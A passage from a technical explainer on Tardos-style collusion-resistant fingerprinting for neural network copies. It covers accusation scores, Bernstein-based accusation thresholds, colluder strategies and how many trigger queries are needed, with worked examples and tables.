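To decide whom to accuse, the owner uses the suspect model's answers to compute an accusation score S for each user. Every score starts at zero. After each query, the owner looks up p, the probability that the trigger's bias vector assigns to the label the model output. Every user who holds that label gains √((1−p)/p), and every other user loses √(p/(1−p)). Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González keep a running total over the t triggers queried so far, so the owner can stop as soon as any score passes the threshold.

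| Bias p of the output label | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | +4.90 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

A match on a rare label raises a user's score the most because few innocent users match it by chance. Among 1,000 innocent users, about 40 hold a label with a bias of 0.04, while about 600 hold a label with a bias of 0.6. A mismatch on a rare label lowers the score only slightly, since nearly everyone lacks that label, including most coalition members. A mismatch on a common label lowers it more, because the user then holds a less common label that the model could have output but didn't.

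Both amounts come from counting a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, subtracting the average for an innocent user, p, and dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)). A match then gives (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p), and a mismatch gives −p/√(p(1−p)) = −√(p/(1−p)).

In the earlier five-user example, C and D merged their copies, and the merged model answered cat, horse, cat, dog. The biases of these labels were 0.80, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.60. The table gives the resulting scores, with each total rounded from the exact values.

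| User | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 | Trigger 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.65 | +0.82 | +1.16 |
| B | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.65 | −1.22 | −0.88 |
| C | −2.00 | +0.50 | +1.53 | +0.82 | +0.84 |
| D | +0.50 | −2.00 | −0.65 | +0.82 | −1.34 |
| E | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.65 | −1.22 | −0.88 |

The innocent user A has the highest score and the guilty user D has the lowest. This is not surprising with only four triggers, because chance alone typically moves an innocent user's score about 2 points away from zero.

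### The score of an innocent user

An innocent user's label matches the model's answer with probability p. The average change in score on one trigger is therefore

p × √((1−p)/p) − (1−p) × √(p/(1−p)) = √(p(1−p)) − √(p(1−p)) = 0,

and the average of its square is

p × (1−p)/p + (1−p) × p/(1−p) = (1−p) + p = 1.

An innocent user's score thus has mean 0 and variance 1 per trigger. The owner draws each user's labels independently for different triggers, so the variances add. After t queries, the score has mean 0 and standard deviation √t.

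The result holds for any coalition strategy, even one that violates the marking assumption, as long as the coalition's answers do not depend on the innocent user's labels. Simone and Škorić (2011) note in *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* that no other pair of rewards and penalties gives mean 0 and variance 1 for every p. They give this as the main reason to keep Tardos's formulas when there are more than two labels.

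### When the normal approximation fails

An innocent user's score is a sum of many independent terms, so the scores of innocent users should approximately follow a normal distribution of width √t. The approximation works well near the middle but can be badly wrong in the far right tail, where false accusations come from.

With few queries, the normal approximation is inaccurate even if all ten labels are equally likely. Suppose the owner submits 18 triggers, the average number in the 2023 tests. An innocent user who matches ten answers by chance scores 10 × 3 − 8 × 0.33 = 27.3, which is 6.4 standard deviations above zero. The normal distribution gives the chance of scoring at least this high as about 6 in 100 billion. The exact chance, from the binomial distribution, is about 2 in a million, more than 30,000 times higher.

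Lopsided biases cause a different problem, because one match on a very rare label can add a lot to an innocent user's score. Simone and Škorić analysed codes without a cutoff. They found that with κ = 0.1, if the coalition sometimes outputs a label that only one member holds, the chance that an innocent user gains more than u on one trigger falls in proportion to u^−4.2 for large u. Doubling u then makes such a gain only about 18 times rarer, whereas on a normal curve a score above 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one above 4. Adding up many triggers makes the middle of the distribution of total scores normal, but the far tail still falls slowly.

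The coalition's strategy also affects the tail, although it cannot change the mean or the variance. Majority voting thins the right tail in larger coalitions, because the coalition then seldom outputs a label that few members hold. Of all strategies, the random-member strategy makes the tail fall off most slowly. A larger κ makes very rare labels less common, which brings the distribution closer to normal.

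Simone and Škorić measured the effect for majority voting, with a false accusation rate of one in ten billion. A normal distribution would put the threshold at 6.36 standard deviations. With three labels, three colluders and a code just long enough to catch them (about 1,290 positions), the correct threshold was 10.4. With ten labels, the normal approximation failed for coalitions of up to six. It worked for larger coalitions, which require longer codes, and in some cases innocent users were accused less often than it predicts.

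A cutoff τ limits the damage from large gains by capping how much one match can add to the score. The cap is 5.0 with τ = 0.038, the value used in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, and 9.9 with τ = 0.01. Even so, the published threshold formula uses a bound that does not assume a normal distribution.

### What the members of a coalition gain

Consider a coalition of c users and a trigger on which b of them hold the label that the merged model outputs. Each of these b members gains (1−p)/√(p(1−p)), and each of the other c − b loses p/√(p(1−p)). Their scores add up to

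(b − cp) / √(p(1−p)).

On average, cp of the coalition's c members would hold the output label by chance. The coalition's total score therefore rises when the label is more common among its members than among all users, and falls when it is less common. If one of five members holds the label, the total changes by +4.1 when p is 0.04, by +1.7 when p is 0.1, and by −4.1 when p is 0.6.

The coalition mean μ is the expected total score of the c colluders for one trigger. Each colluder gains μ/c per trigger on average, and at least one always scores at least the average. The colluders can keep some members' scores low by mostly using another member's labels, but this raises that member's score.

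Under the random-member strategy, the member whose label the model outputs on a trigger always matches. The other members' scores average zero, as innocent users' scores do, because the owner drew their labels independently of that member's. If ten labels are equally likely, each match adds 3, so μ = 3 for a coalition of any size. The next table shows an illustrative calculation for 100 queries, assuming no marking violations.

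| User | Share of answers matched | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 10% | 0 | 10.0 |
| Leaks alone | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| One of 2 colluders | 55% | 150 | 16.6 |
| One of 5 colluders | 28% | 60 | 15.0 |
| One of 10 colluders | 19% | 30 | 13.1 |

With ten colluders, their average score is only three standard deviations of an innocent user's score above zero. Quadrupling the number of queries, t, would double this distance, because the colluders' average score grows with t while the standard deviation of an innocent user's score grows only with √t. For the same reason, the number of queries needed grows with the square of the coalition size.

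A marking violation, in which the model outputs a label that no colluder holds, reduces μ because b = 0 and every colluder loses √(p/(1−p)). Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González observed that the theory of guilty scores stops applying when such violations occur, and they measured the scores on merged networks instead. A rough calculation suggests that a low violation rate reduces μ only slightly. Suppose two colluders use the random-member strategy, but on 5 percent of triggers their model outputs a label that neither holds, whether or not their own labels agree. With ten equally likely labels, μ falls from 3 to about 2.8. If the model's outputs are independent of both colluders' labels, μ is zero.

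### Why the two-label code gives μ = 2/π

With Tardos's two-label density, μ is the same for every strategy that respects the marking assumption. To keep the proof short, we ignore the cutoff. Let p be the probability of label 1 and b the number of coalition members who hold it. If the model outputs 1, the coalition's total changes by (b − cp)/√(p(1−p)). If it outputs 0, the total changes by the negative of that amount.

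For a given p, the probability that exactly b members hold label 1 is the number of ways to choose b members out of c, times p^b × (1−p)^(c−b). Tardos's density is 1/(π√(p(1−p))). Multiplying the change for an answer of 1 by this probability and by the density gives, apart from the number of ways and the factor 1/π,

(b − cp) × p^(b−1) × (1−p)^(c−b−1).

This is the derivative of p^b × (1−p)^(c−b), so its integral over all p is the value of that expression at p = 1 minus its value at p = 0. If the members disagree, b lies strictly between 0 and c, so both values are zero and the integral is zero. The coalition therefore gains nothing on average from these triggers, whichever label it chooses.

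Only triggers on which all members hold the same label contribute to μ. If all hold 1, the integral is 1, and the model must output 1. If all hold 0, the integral is −1, but the model must output 0, which reverses the sign. Each case contributes 1/π, so μ = 2/π, or about 0.64.

All the average evidence therefore comes from triggers on which the colluders all hold the same label and so have no choice. Lopsided biases keep such triggers common. With Tardos's density, 20 colluders all agree on about 25 percent of triggers, compared with about one in 500,000 if both labels always had probability one half. Because the average evidence comes only from these triggers, marking violations are especially harmful in a two-label code. If the merged model gives the wrong label on a share v of the triggers where all colluders agree, μ falls to (2/π)(1−2v), which reaches zero when v is one half.

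### What happens with uniform biases

Uniform biases give a higher μ against the random-member strategy, but they let a large coalition avoid detection. With ten equally likely labels, the total for one trigger is (b − c/10)/0.3. If the model outputs a label that only one member holds, the total is negative once c exceeds 10. The next table gives μ when a coalition always outputs the label that the fewest of its members hold. These figures are calculated from the formula for the total and are not published measurements.

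| Colluders | μ, ten equally likely labels | μ, two equally likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 0.03 | −2.4 |
| 11 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| 20 | −3.2 | −3.5 |

With two labels, μ is zero for three colluders because, as described earlier, they match no more answers than innocent users do. For four colluders, μ is −0.5, so more queries would push their average score further below that of innocent users. If one label has probability 0.9, the same strategy gives three colluders a μ of about 1.15.

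*Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Laarhoven, 2019) recommends setting every bias to one half when a two-label code has to resist only two colluders. This gives a μ of 1, compared with 0.64 for Tardos's density.

A formula used by Simone and Škorić shows how the concentration κ makes a code with three or more labels safe against every strategy. They write μ as a weighted average of terms that contain the factor

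1/2 − κ + (b/c)(κq − 1).

As b/c goes from 0 to 1, the factor goes from 1/2 − κ to κ(q−1) − 1/2. It stays positive if κ is between 1/(2(q−1)) and 1/2. For ten labels, this gives the safe range of about 0.06 to 0.5. The other parts of each term are also positive in this range, so no choice of labels can make μ negative. At κ = 100, the factor is negative whenever fewer than about a tenth of the members hold the output label.

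The protection from a small κ comes with a lower μ against the random-member strategy. With ten labels and no cutoff, μ against this strategy is 1.30 at κ = 0.1, 2.33 at κ = 0.5 and 3.00 at κ = 100. The number of queries required is roughly proportional to 1/μ², so an owner who chooses κ = 0.1 instead of 100 needs about five times as many. When κ is close to 1/q, colluders lower μ the most by majority voting. According to Simone and Škorić, with the best κ for the owner, μ is still at least about 1.4 for ten labels and about 0.8 for three.

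### Other ways to score each user

Tardos's original score ignored every position where the answer was 0. Škorić and colleagues calculated that μ is about 1/π with this score, half the value above, because only the positions where all colluders hold a 1 contribute. In 2007, Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik introduced the symmetric score, which uses every answer. Simone and Škorić credit this change with making the code four times shorter.

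For the two-label code, Škorić and colleagues proved in 2006 that the weights √((1−p)/p) and √(p/(1−p)) give the shortest code that Tardos's method of proof can guarantee, whatever density the owner uses for the biases. Other weights may be better under a different proof, or if the colluders' strategy is known. The choice of weights matters only if the biases vary. At κ = 100, they vary so little that every match adds about 3 and every mismatch subtracts about 0.33, so the score does little more than count matches.

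If the owner knows the strategy and the coalition size, the best score for judging users one at a time is the log-likelihood ratio. For each answer the model gives, this score adds the logarithm of the answer's probability if the user is guilty divided by its probability if the user is innocent. Meerwald and Furon (2011) explain in *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes* that this score is hard to use in practice because the answers do not reveal the strategy unless the owner already knows how many people colluded. Tardos's score separates guilty and innocent users less sharply, but in the two-label code its mean and variance depend only on the coalition size, not on the strategy.

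Owners of neural networks can learn the colluders' strategy more easily than film distributors can, because they can merge their own copies and examine the result. The 2023 scheme of Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González estimates how often colluders and innocent users receive each change in Tardos's score, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios of these frequencies. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the owner guesses the way the real colluders merged their copies. In federated learning, the copies also change constantly, and in 2024 the same researchers warned that repeating the estimation could require too much computation.

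Another score requires no knowledge of the strategy and works better than Tardos's against very large coalitions. It adds 1/p − 1 for a match and subtracts 1 for a mismatch, so matches on rare labels count even more:

| Bias p | Tardos score, match / mismatch | Later score, match / mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | +4.90 / −0.20 | +24 / −1 |
| 0.1 | +3.00 / −0.33 | +9 / −1 |
| 0.6 | +0.82 / −1.22 | +0.67 / −1 |

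Researchers describe this score as capacity-achieving because, as coalitions grow, the code length it requires approaches the theoretical minimum. For two labels, Laarhoven gives the length as (π²/2)c² × ln n with the symmetric Tardos score and 2c² × ln n with the best alternatives, a saving of about 60 percent. An innocent user's score still averages zero, but its variance per trigger is (1−p)/p instead of 1. At p = 0.04, the variance is 24. The owner therefore has to adjust the threshold to the labels the model outputs, and one chance match on a very rare label does more harm. These drawbacks matter most when the owner can make only a few queries.

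### Scoring groups of users

All these scores are calculated separately for each user, so they leave out evidence about combinations of users. In the five-user example, C is the only user who holds "cat" on trigger 3. If the marking assumption holds, every coalition that could have produced the model's answers includes C, even though A has a higher score. A joint decoder, which scores groups of users instead of individuals, can use this evidence.

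Joint decoding can identify colluders from fewer answers, but the number of groups to score grows quickly with the number of customers. A million customers form about 500 billion pairs. Meerwald and Furon avoid most of this work by scoring individuals first, discarding those who appear innocent, and forming groups only from the remaining suspects. Once they have accused someone, they treat that person's codeword as known, so answers that person's copy could not have supplied become stronger evidence against the other colluders.

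Computation is less of an obstacle for an owner with few users. A hundred users form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, which an ordinary computer can score. Marking violations are a more serious problem for neural networks. The deduction about C depends on a single answer, which could be a violation. A joint decoder for networks would therefore have to treat an answer that no member of a group holds as unlikely for that group, but not impossible.

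## Setting the accusation threshold

The owner accuses any user whose score S exceeds a threshold Z, which is set so that an innocent user's chance of exceeding it is at most ε, the allowed false accusation rate. Z must rise with the number of queries t because innocent users' scores vary more by chance as answers accumulate. The published threshold uses Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any number of queries, because the normal curve can badly underestimate how often an innocent user gets a very high score.

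### From Bernstein's inequality to a formula

Suppose that t independent random amounts each average zero and that none can exceed a. If their variances add up to V, Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that their sum exceeds Z to

exp(−(Z²/2) / (V + aZ/3)).

An innocent user's score is such a sum. Its variance is 1 per trigger, so V = t. The most a user can gain on one trigger is √((1−τ)/τ), where τ is the cutoff. This is slightly less than 1/√τ, so we can set a = 1/√τ. The chance of accusing a particular innocent user is then at most

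exp(−(Z²/2t) / (1 + Z/(3t√τ))).

Earlier proofs for Tardos codes mostly used the cruder Markov inequality. *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* replaced it with Bernstein's inequality for false accusations and the related Bennett inequality for misses.

The derivation of Bernstein's bound shows why the largest possible gain matters. For any positive λ, the chance that S exceeds Z is at most the mean of e^(λS) divided by e^(λZ). Because the gains on different triggers are independent, the mean of e^(λS) is a product of t factors, one per trigger. Each gain has mean 0, variance 1 and maximum a, so each factor is below exp((λ²/2)/(1 − λa/3)). Choosing λ = Z/(t + aZ/3) gives the bound.

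To find the threshold, the owner sets the bound equal to ε. With L = ln(1/ε), this gives the quadratic equation

Z² − (2L/(3√τ))Z − 2Lt = 0,

whose positive solution is

Z = L[1/(3√τ) + √(1/(9τ) + 2t/L)].

The formulas in the papers on neural networks have two sign problems that affect implementation. In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González printed the bound without the minus sign in the exponent, which makes the right-hand side greater than one, so it limits nothing. Their 2024 paper gives the correct bound. That paper and *BlackCATT* write the threshold as ln ε times a bracket with a ± before the square root. Since ln ε is negative, only the minus sign gives a positive threshold.

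### Thresholds for typical settings

The table gives the threshold for each of the three cutoffs described earlier. It uses ε = 10⁻⁶, as in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, which makes L 13.8.

| Queries t | Normal approximation | τ = 0.038 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 57 | 98 | 293 |
| 100 | 48 | 81 | 116 | 300 |
| 250 | 75 | 110 | 141 | 313 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 192 | 219 | 367 |

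The term 2t/L in the formula accounts for the ordinary spread of innocent scores. On its own it would give Z = √(2Lt), or about 53 at t = 100. This is above the value of 48 for a normal curve because L is slightly larger than a normal curve requires. According to *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, an exact calculation for a normal curve would replace L with a number 16 percent smaller at ε = 10⁻⁷ and 12 percent smaller at 10⁻¹⁰.

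The terms containing τ raise the threshold from 53 to 81. They account for the risk that a few lucky matches on rare labels lift an innocent user's score. This risk matters most after few queries. At τ = 0.038, the threshold is 12.7 standard deviations of an innocent user's score after 20 queries, but only 6.1 after 1,000. The threshold never falls below 2L/(3√τ), which is about 47. Since one match adds at most 5.0, the owner cannot accuse anyone before the 11th query, even someone who matches the rarest possible label every time.

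A smaller τ raises the threshold because it lets a single match add more to a user's score. At τ = 0.001, one match can add up to 31.6 points. The allowance for such large gains makes up so much of the threshold that the threshold rises by only a quarter when the number of queries increases from 20 to 1,000.

The formula uses the largest gain that the code permits, but after the queries the owner knows which labels the model gave and how probable each one was. Given those answers, only the innocent user's labels are still random, so the owner can replace τ with the smallest bias among the labels the model gave. If ten labels are equally likely, that bias is 0.1, and the threshold at t = 100 falls from 81 to 69.

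The owner could also calculate the tail of an innocent user's score distribution directly from the known biases and answers. If the labels are equally likely, the binomial distribution is enough. If the biases vary, the owner can estimate the tail by simulation, but ordinary simulation would need many millions of simulated users to measure a probability of one in a million. Meerwald and Furon use a rare-event estimator, which needs far fewer.

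All these thresholds apply to a single check made after a preset number of queries. Checking after every query gives an innocent user's score more chances to exceed the threshold.

### The risk to one user and to all users

The rate ε is the probability of accusing a particular innocent user. It is the relevant error rate when the owner already suspects one person from other evidence, such as download records, and tests only that person's codeword. An owner who computes everyone's score and accuses whoever exceeds Z needs to limit the probability of accusing at least one innocent user. With n users, that probability is at most nε, even if their scores are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

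The owner sets ε by dividing the acceptable total risk of accusing anyone innocent by n. The next table shows this calculation for a total risk of one in 10,000, with τ = 0.038.

| Users n | ε | L | Z at t = 100 | Z at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 81 | 192 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 23.0 | 118 | 258 |

Multiplying the number of users by 10,000 raises the threshold by only 45 percent at 100 queries and 35 percent at 1,000, because the threshold depends on ε through L, which equals ln n plus a constant for a fixed total risk. If an owner with a million users kept ε at 10⁻⁶, the guarantee would not be useful, since it would allow an average of one false accusation per investigation.

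An owner who investigates many suspect models should divide the risk of a false accusation among them too. Testing 50 models against 100 users requires 5,000 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false accusation across all of them below one in 10,000, ε has to be 2 × 10⁻⁸.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound follows from how the owner assigned labels to the innocent user, A, and does not depend on how the suspect model works.

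The owner must have drawn A's labels independently for each trigger, with the probabilities in the bias vectors. If a label's recorded probability is 0.1, A must have had a one in ten chance of getting it, or A's score no longer averages zero. If a faulty random number generator repeated the same draws on several triggers, the average would stay at zero, but A's chance matches would come in groups and high scores would be more common than the bound allows.

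The owner must also fix the biases before seeing the suspect model's answers. An owner who chose them afterwards could give almost any user a high score by declaring that user's matching labels rare. The scheme also keeps the biases secret, mainly to prevent misses. The limit on false accusations would still hold if a coalition learned them, because a coalition that knows "cat" has probability 0.8 on some trigger still doesn't know whether A holds "cat".

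Finally, the suspect model's answers must be independent of A's labels, given the biases. This normally holds for a model merged from other users' copies, because the owner drew those users' labels independently of A's. It also holds for a network unrelated to the owner's. Such a network might answer "8" to every noise image, but A is no more likely to have the label "8" on those triggers than the biases imply.

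These conditions do not include the marking assumption. If the model answers "horse" when all the colluders hold "cat" or "dog", A still matches with the probability that the bias vector gives to "horse". *BlackCATT* describes the guarantee as independent of how colluders combine their copies. In the 2023 experiments, pruning (setting 80 percent of the kernels' weights to zero) after merging two copies made the model violate the marking assumption on 31.7 percent of triggers. With that many violations, the owner needs more queries to catch a colluder, but innocent users are no less protected.

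### How training can make answers depend on innocent users

Even if no attacker knows A's codeword, training can make the answers depend on A's labels without anyone intending it.

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy that already carries their own trigger labels, and the server applies the average of the participants' updates to every copy. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González warned in 2024 that these updates probably contain traces of the participant's own labels, which can then spread to other copies. If A's copy labels a trigger "cat", A's update may push the other copies slightly towards "cat" on that trigger. If someone else later leaks their copy, it could give some of A's labels.

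A small leak of this kind can make a false accusation much more likely if the owner makes many queries. Suppose ten labels are equally likely, and the suspect model gives A's label on 5 percent of triggers because of A's updates. On the rest, it matches A's label one time in ten by chance. With τ = 0.038 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the chance of accusing A is about one in four million after 100 queries, which is still below ε, but about 13 percent after 1,000. The leak adds 0.15 points per query to A's average score, or 150 points after 1,000 queries, while the threshold rises much more slowly. Extra queries normally make an accusation more reliable, but here they would make it less reliable. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the real effect would depend on how much of each mark survives averaging with other participants' updates.

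Tuning the triggers creates a different problem, because the finished images may contain information about the codebook. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues repeatedly adjust the shared trigger images during training so that the copies learn their labels more easily and merged copies remain traceable, and this adjustment uses networks that have learned the labels.

Suppose there are 20 users, each label has probability 0.1, and five users happen to hold "cat" on one trigger instead of the expected two. Adjusting the image to suit all 20 copies might make any network, even an unrelated one, slightly more likely to label it "cat". If the suspect model then outputs "cat", a quarter of the users match instead of a tenth. The average user gains 0.5 points on that trigger, whereas the proof assumes an average gain of zero. If this happened on many triggers, innocent users' scores would rise together.

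An owner could test for either problem by drawing spare codewords from the same biases and keeping them out of all training and tuning, so that they satisfy the conditions by construction. The owner could then score real and spare codewords against unrelated networks and against test models merged from known copies. If users with no part in a test model regularly scored higher than the spare codewords, the bound would not protect them.

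### How the threshold affects misses

For a fixed set of answers, raising the threshold Z makes false accusations rarer and misses more common. The owner misses a coalition only if every member scores at most Z, in which case the c colluders' scores total at most cZ. Their expected total is μt, where μ is the coalition mean, so a miss is unlikely if μt is well above cZ.

The next table shows the effect in an example calculation with ten equally likely labels and 100 queries. Five colluders answer each query with the label of a randomly chosen member. The owner wants a false accusation rate ε of at most one in a million.

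| Rule for setting Z | Matches needed | Actual chance of accusing a given innocent user | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 25 | 1 in 76,000 | below 0.1% |
| Exact calculation | 28 | 1 in 3 million | below 1% |
| Bernstein, with 0.1 for τ | 31 | 1 in 165 million | about 11% |
| Bernstein, with τ = 0.038 | 35 | 1 in 70 billion | about 65% |

The normal approximation gives a false accusation rate 13 times the allowed rate. The published threshold makes the rate about 70,000 times lower than the owner's limit, but it misses most coalitions of five at this number of queries. The colluders' expected total score is 300, below cZ, which is about 406. Replacing the cutoff with the true bias removes much of the loss, and the exact calculation removes nearly all of it. If the owner had a million users and set ε to 10⁻¹⁰, the published formula would require 46 matches and miss the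 coalition more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Asking more queries also reduces misses without loosening the limit on false accusations, because the expected total grows in proportion to t while the threshold grows more slowly. In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González had 1,000 triggers available and accused any user who met either this threshold or the likelihood-ratio test described earlier. They found no misses in any experiment, including a sample of 2,500 coalitions of six, even after fine-tuning or pruning. They attribute this to the threshold, because they had set up the likelihood-ratio test without allowing for such attacks.

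### Strategies that raise false accusations

If the conditions hold and the owner uses the Bernstein threshold, no coalition can push the false accusation rate above ε. But a coalition with a good strategy can lower its members' scores until the owner has to lower the threshold Z to catch anyone. Theorists therefore fix the miss rate and compare how many false accusations each strategy causes.

*Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes* (Simone and Škorić, 2011) sets the threshold at a colluder's expected score, μt/c, which gives a miss rate of about one half. A collusion strategy that reduces μ lowers this threshold towards the scores of innocent users. In long codes, innocent users' scores are approximately normally distributed, so the strategy with the lowest μ causes the most false accusations.

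To minimise μ, the colluders choose one label on each trigger according to the share x of members who hold it. In a large coalition, they should pick the available label with the lowest value of

(1/2 − κ + x(κq − 1)) / √(x(1−x)),

where q is the number of labels and κ is the concentration of the bias vectors. For κ between 1/(2(q−1)) and 1/2, the lowest point of this curve is at x = (1/(2κ) − 1)/(q−2). With ten labels, the best share for the colluders is:

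| Concentration κ | Share of members holding the ideal label | Resulting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | majority voting |
| 0.2 | 19% | between majority and minority voting |
| 0.3 | 8% | close to minority voting in most coalitions |
| 0.5 | 0% | minority voting |

At κ = 0.2, for example, a coalition of 16 would choose a label that three members hold over one that eight hold. The colluders need to know κ to use this strategy, but not the bias vectors.

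The attack becomes very powerful as κ approaches 1/2, especially for large coalitions, although more labels weaken this effect. *BlackCATT* uses κ = 0.5, at the edge of the range in which μ cannot become negative. This setting is a weakness mainly against colluders who can choose their answer to each trigger separately.

For short codes and small coalitions, the strategy with the lowest μ does not always cause the most false accusations, because the strategy also affects how often innocent users get extreme scores. Majority voting makes such scores rarer than minority voting does. Simone and Škorić found points where a small increase in κ switched the μ-minimising strategy from one to the other. In an example with three labels and seven colluders, below the switch, innocent users had fewer high scores than a normal curve predicts, down to probabilities of about 10⁻¹⁷. Above the switch, they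 had more high scores than the curve predicts once the probability fell below about 10⁻⁸. Simone and Škorić infer that just below such a switch, minimising μ is not the best strategy for a small coalition. A better strategy would have to do more to make innocent users' scores extreme, but they did not identify one. In their later comparison, the strongest strategy also varied with the number of labels, the code length and the coalition size.

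Colluders who average their weights may end up near the worst strategy for the owner without choosing a strategy at all. The 2023 experiments suggested that averaging small networks has an effect similar to majority voting. At κ = 0.1, majority voting is the strategy that minimises μ, whereas at κ = 100 it gives the colluders high scores. This probably explains why Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González needed fewer queries with κ = 100.

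## How many triggers and queries are needed

After t queries, one of c colluders has an average score of μt/c, where μ is the coalition mean. The threshold Z grows more slowly, roughly as √(2tL), where L stands for ln(1/ε) and ε is the allowed false accusation rate for one innocent user. The average guilty score overtakes the threshold when

t > 2c²L/μ².

Doubling the coalition therefore quadruples the number of queries. Adding users increases it far less, because an innocent user's chance of scoring above a given multiple of √t falls exponentially with the square of that multiple, so a slightly higher threshold makes up for many more users. If the total risk of accusing anyone innocent stays the same, doubling the number of users adds 0.69 to L. At ε = 10⁻⁶, that requires 5 percent more queries, and going from 100 users to a million requires 67 percent more.

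Tardos proved that every code needs at least a constant times c²L positions. According to Škorić and colleagues, his proof covers coalitions that may also output unreadable answers or labels that none of their members holds. This makes no difference with two labels, but with more, a coalition limited to its own labels is easier to trace, and the code length can grow more slowly than c² if the number of labels also grows.

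### The constant for two labels

Tardos's original code has 100c²L positions, and later work reduced the constant 100 by a factor of about 20. The table gives the number of triggers for six colluders and ε = 10⁻⁶, where c²L is about 497. Unlike the original score, which ignores every answer of 0, the symmetric score uses all the answers.

| Constant | Score | Support | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
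| 100 | original | proof | 49,700 |
| 85 | original | proof | 42,300 |
| 4π² ≈ 39.5 | original | proof for large coalitions | 19,600 |
| 2π² ≈ 19.7 | original | normal approximation, later a proof for large coalitions | 9,800 |
| π² ≈ 9.87 | symmetric | proof for large coalitions | 4,900 |
| π²/2 ≈ 4.93 | symmetric | normal approximation, later a proof for large coalitions | 2,450 |

Tardos's original constant was 100 partly because he required an unnecessarily low miss rate, ε^(c/4). For six colluders and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is one in a billion. Škorić and colleagues found that the constant could fall only to about 90 at this miss rate, but to about 45 if the owner tolerated more misses.

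The law above reproduces both figures from the normal approximation. The original score has a μ of about 1/π, which gives 2π², and the symmetric score has 2/π, which gives π²/2. The first proofs gave constants twice as large because they relied on the loose upper bound 1 + x + x² for e^x when limiting how often innocent users score highly. For small x, a coefficient only slightly above 1/2 on x² is enough, and using 1 instead has the same effect as doubling the variance of innocent scores.

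Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) let this coefficient vary in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*. It approaches 1/2 as coalitions grow, so they could prove the constant π²/2 without assuming that scores are normally distributed.

The proof of π²/2 does not cover a coalition of six, because the constant approaches that limit slowly, with an error that shrinks only as c^(−1/3). Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a constant of 23.79 works for every coalition of two or more, provided the allowed miss rate is no smaller than ε. For six colluders this gives about 11,800 triggers. Solving their conditions for exactly six colluders and a miss rate of one in a thousand lowers the constant to about 13, or roughly 6,500 triggers. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with 25 colluders in which the constant is still 8.46. The figure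 of 2,450 is therefore only an estimate for six colluders, and an owner who wants the guarantee from Laarhoven and de Weger's proof needs more than twice as many triggers.

Other codes can be shorter. Laarhoven and de Weger report that the codes of Nuida and colleagues, which draw each bias from a small set of values, have constants below 5 for some small coalitions. For large coalitions, no two-label code can have a constant below 2. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) noted that no practical construction had reached this limit, but the capacity-achieving scores described earlier have since reached it.

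### What more labels save

For q labels and large coalitions, the corresponding limit is

t = 2c²L/(q−1).

It follows from the capacity of a fingerprinting code, which Boesten and Škorić calculated in *Asymptotic fingerprinting capacity for non-binary alphabets* (2011). Capacity is the most information per position that can help identify a colluder, however the coalition chooses its labels. It equals (q−1)/(2c² ln q), measured in symbols that can each take q values. Identifying one of n users takes ln n / ln q such symbols, and dividing this by the capacity gives 2c² ln n/(q−1) positions. To allow for errors, papers on these codes replace ln n with ln(n/ε₁), where ε₁ is the total risk of accusing anyone innocent. Since ε = ε₁/n, this logarithm equals L.

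For six colluders and ε = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 995 triggers with two labels and 111 with ten.

Some papers print a smaller limit for the code length because their formulas include an extra factor of ln 2. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen, 2012) gives the length as 2 ln 2 × c²/(q−1) × ln(n/ε₁), and Laarhoven and de Weger include the same factor in their formula for two labels. The factor is correct only if the last logarithm has base 2, because ln 2 × log₂ x equals ln x. With a natural logarithm, the formula gives 690 triggers for two labels instead of 995, which is 31 percent too few.

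Ten equally likely labels meet the limit against one strategy, in which the merged model gives the label of a randomly chosen member. In that case μ is √(q−1) = 3, so the law gives exactly 2c²L/(q−1). Boesten and Škorić found that, in large coalitions, answers chosen this way carry the same amount of information whatever the biases are. The lower μ at a small concentration κ is therefore a weakness of Tardos's score, and a better score could recover much of the loss.

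Protecting against every strategy takes more triggers. With the best κ, Tardos's score has a μ of at least about 1.4 for ten labels, so the law requires roughly 510 triggers for six colluders, still only a fifth of the 2,450 needed with two labels.

Boesten and Škorić warn that a code with many labels can effectively have only two. This happens if a system hides an eight-valued symbol as three separate bits and colluders can attack each bit on its own. A classifier's label has no separate bits to attack, but a merged network can still output a label that no colluder holds.

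### Query counts for one, two and six colluders

The simple law leaves out the part of the threshold that guards against lucky matches on rare labels. Setting μt/c equal to the full Bernstein threshold gives

t = 2c²L/μ² + 2cL/(3μ√τ),

where τ is the cutoff. The second term grows only in proportion to c, so it matters most for small coalitions.

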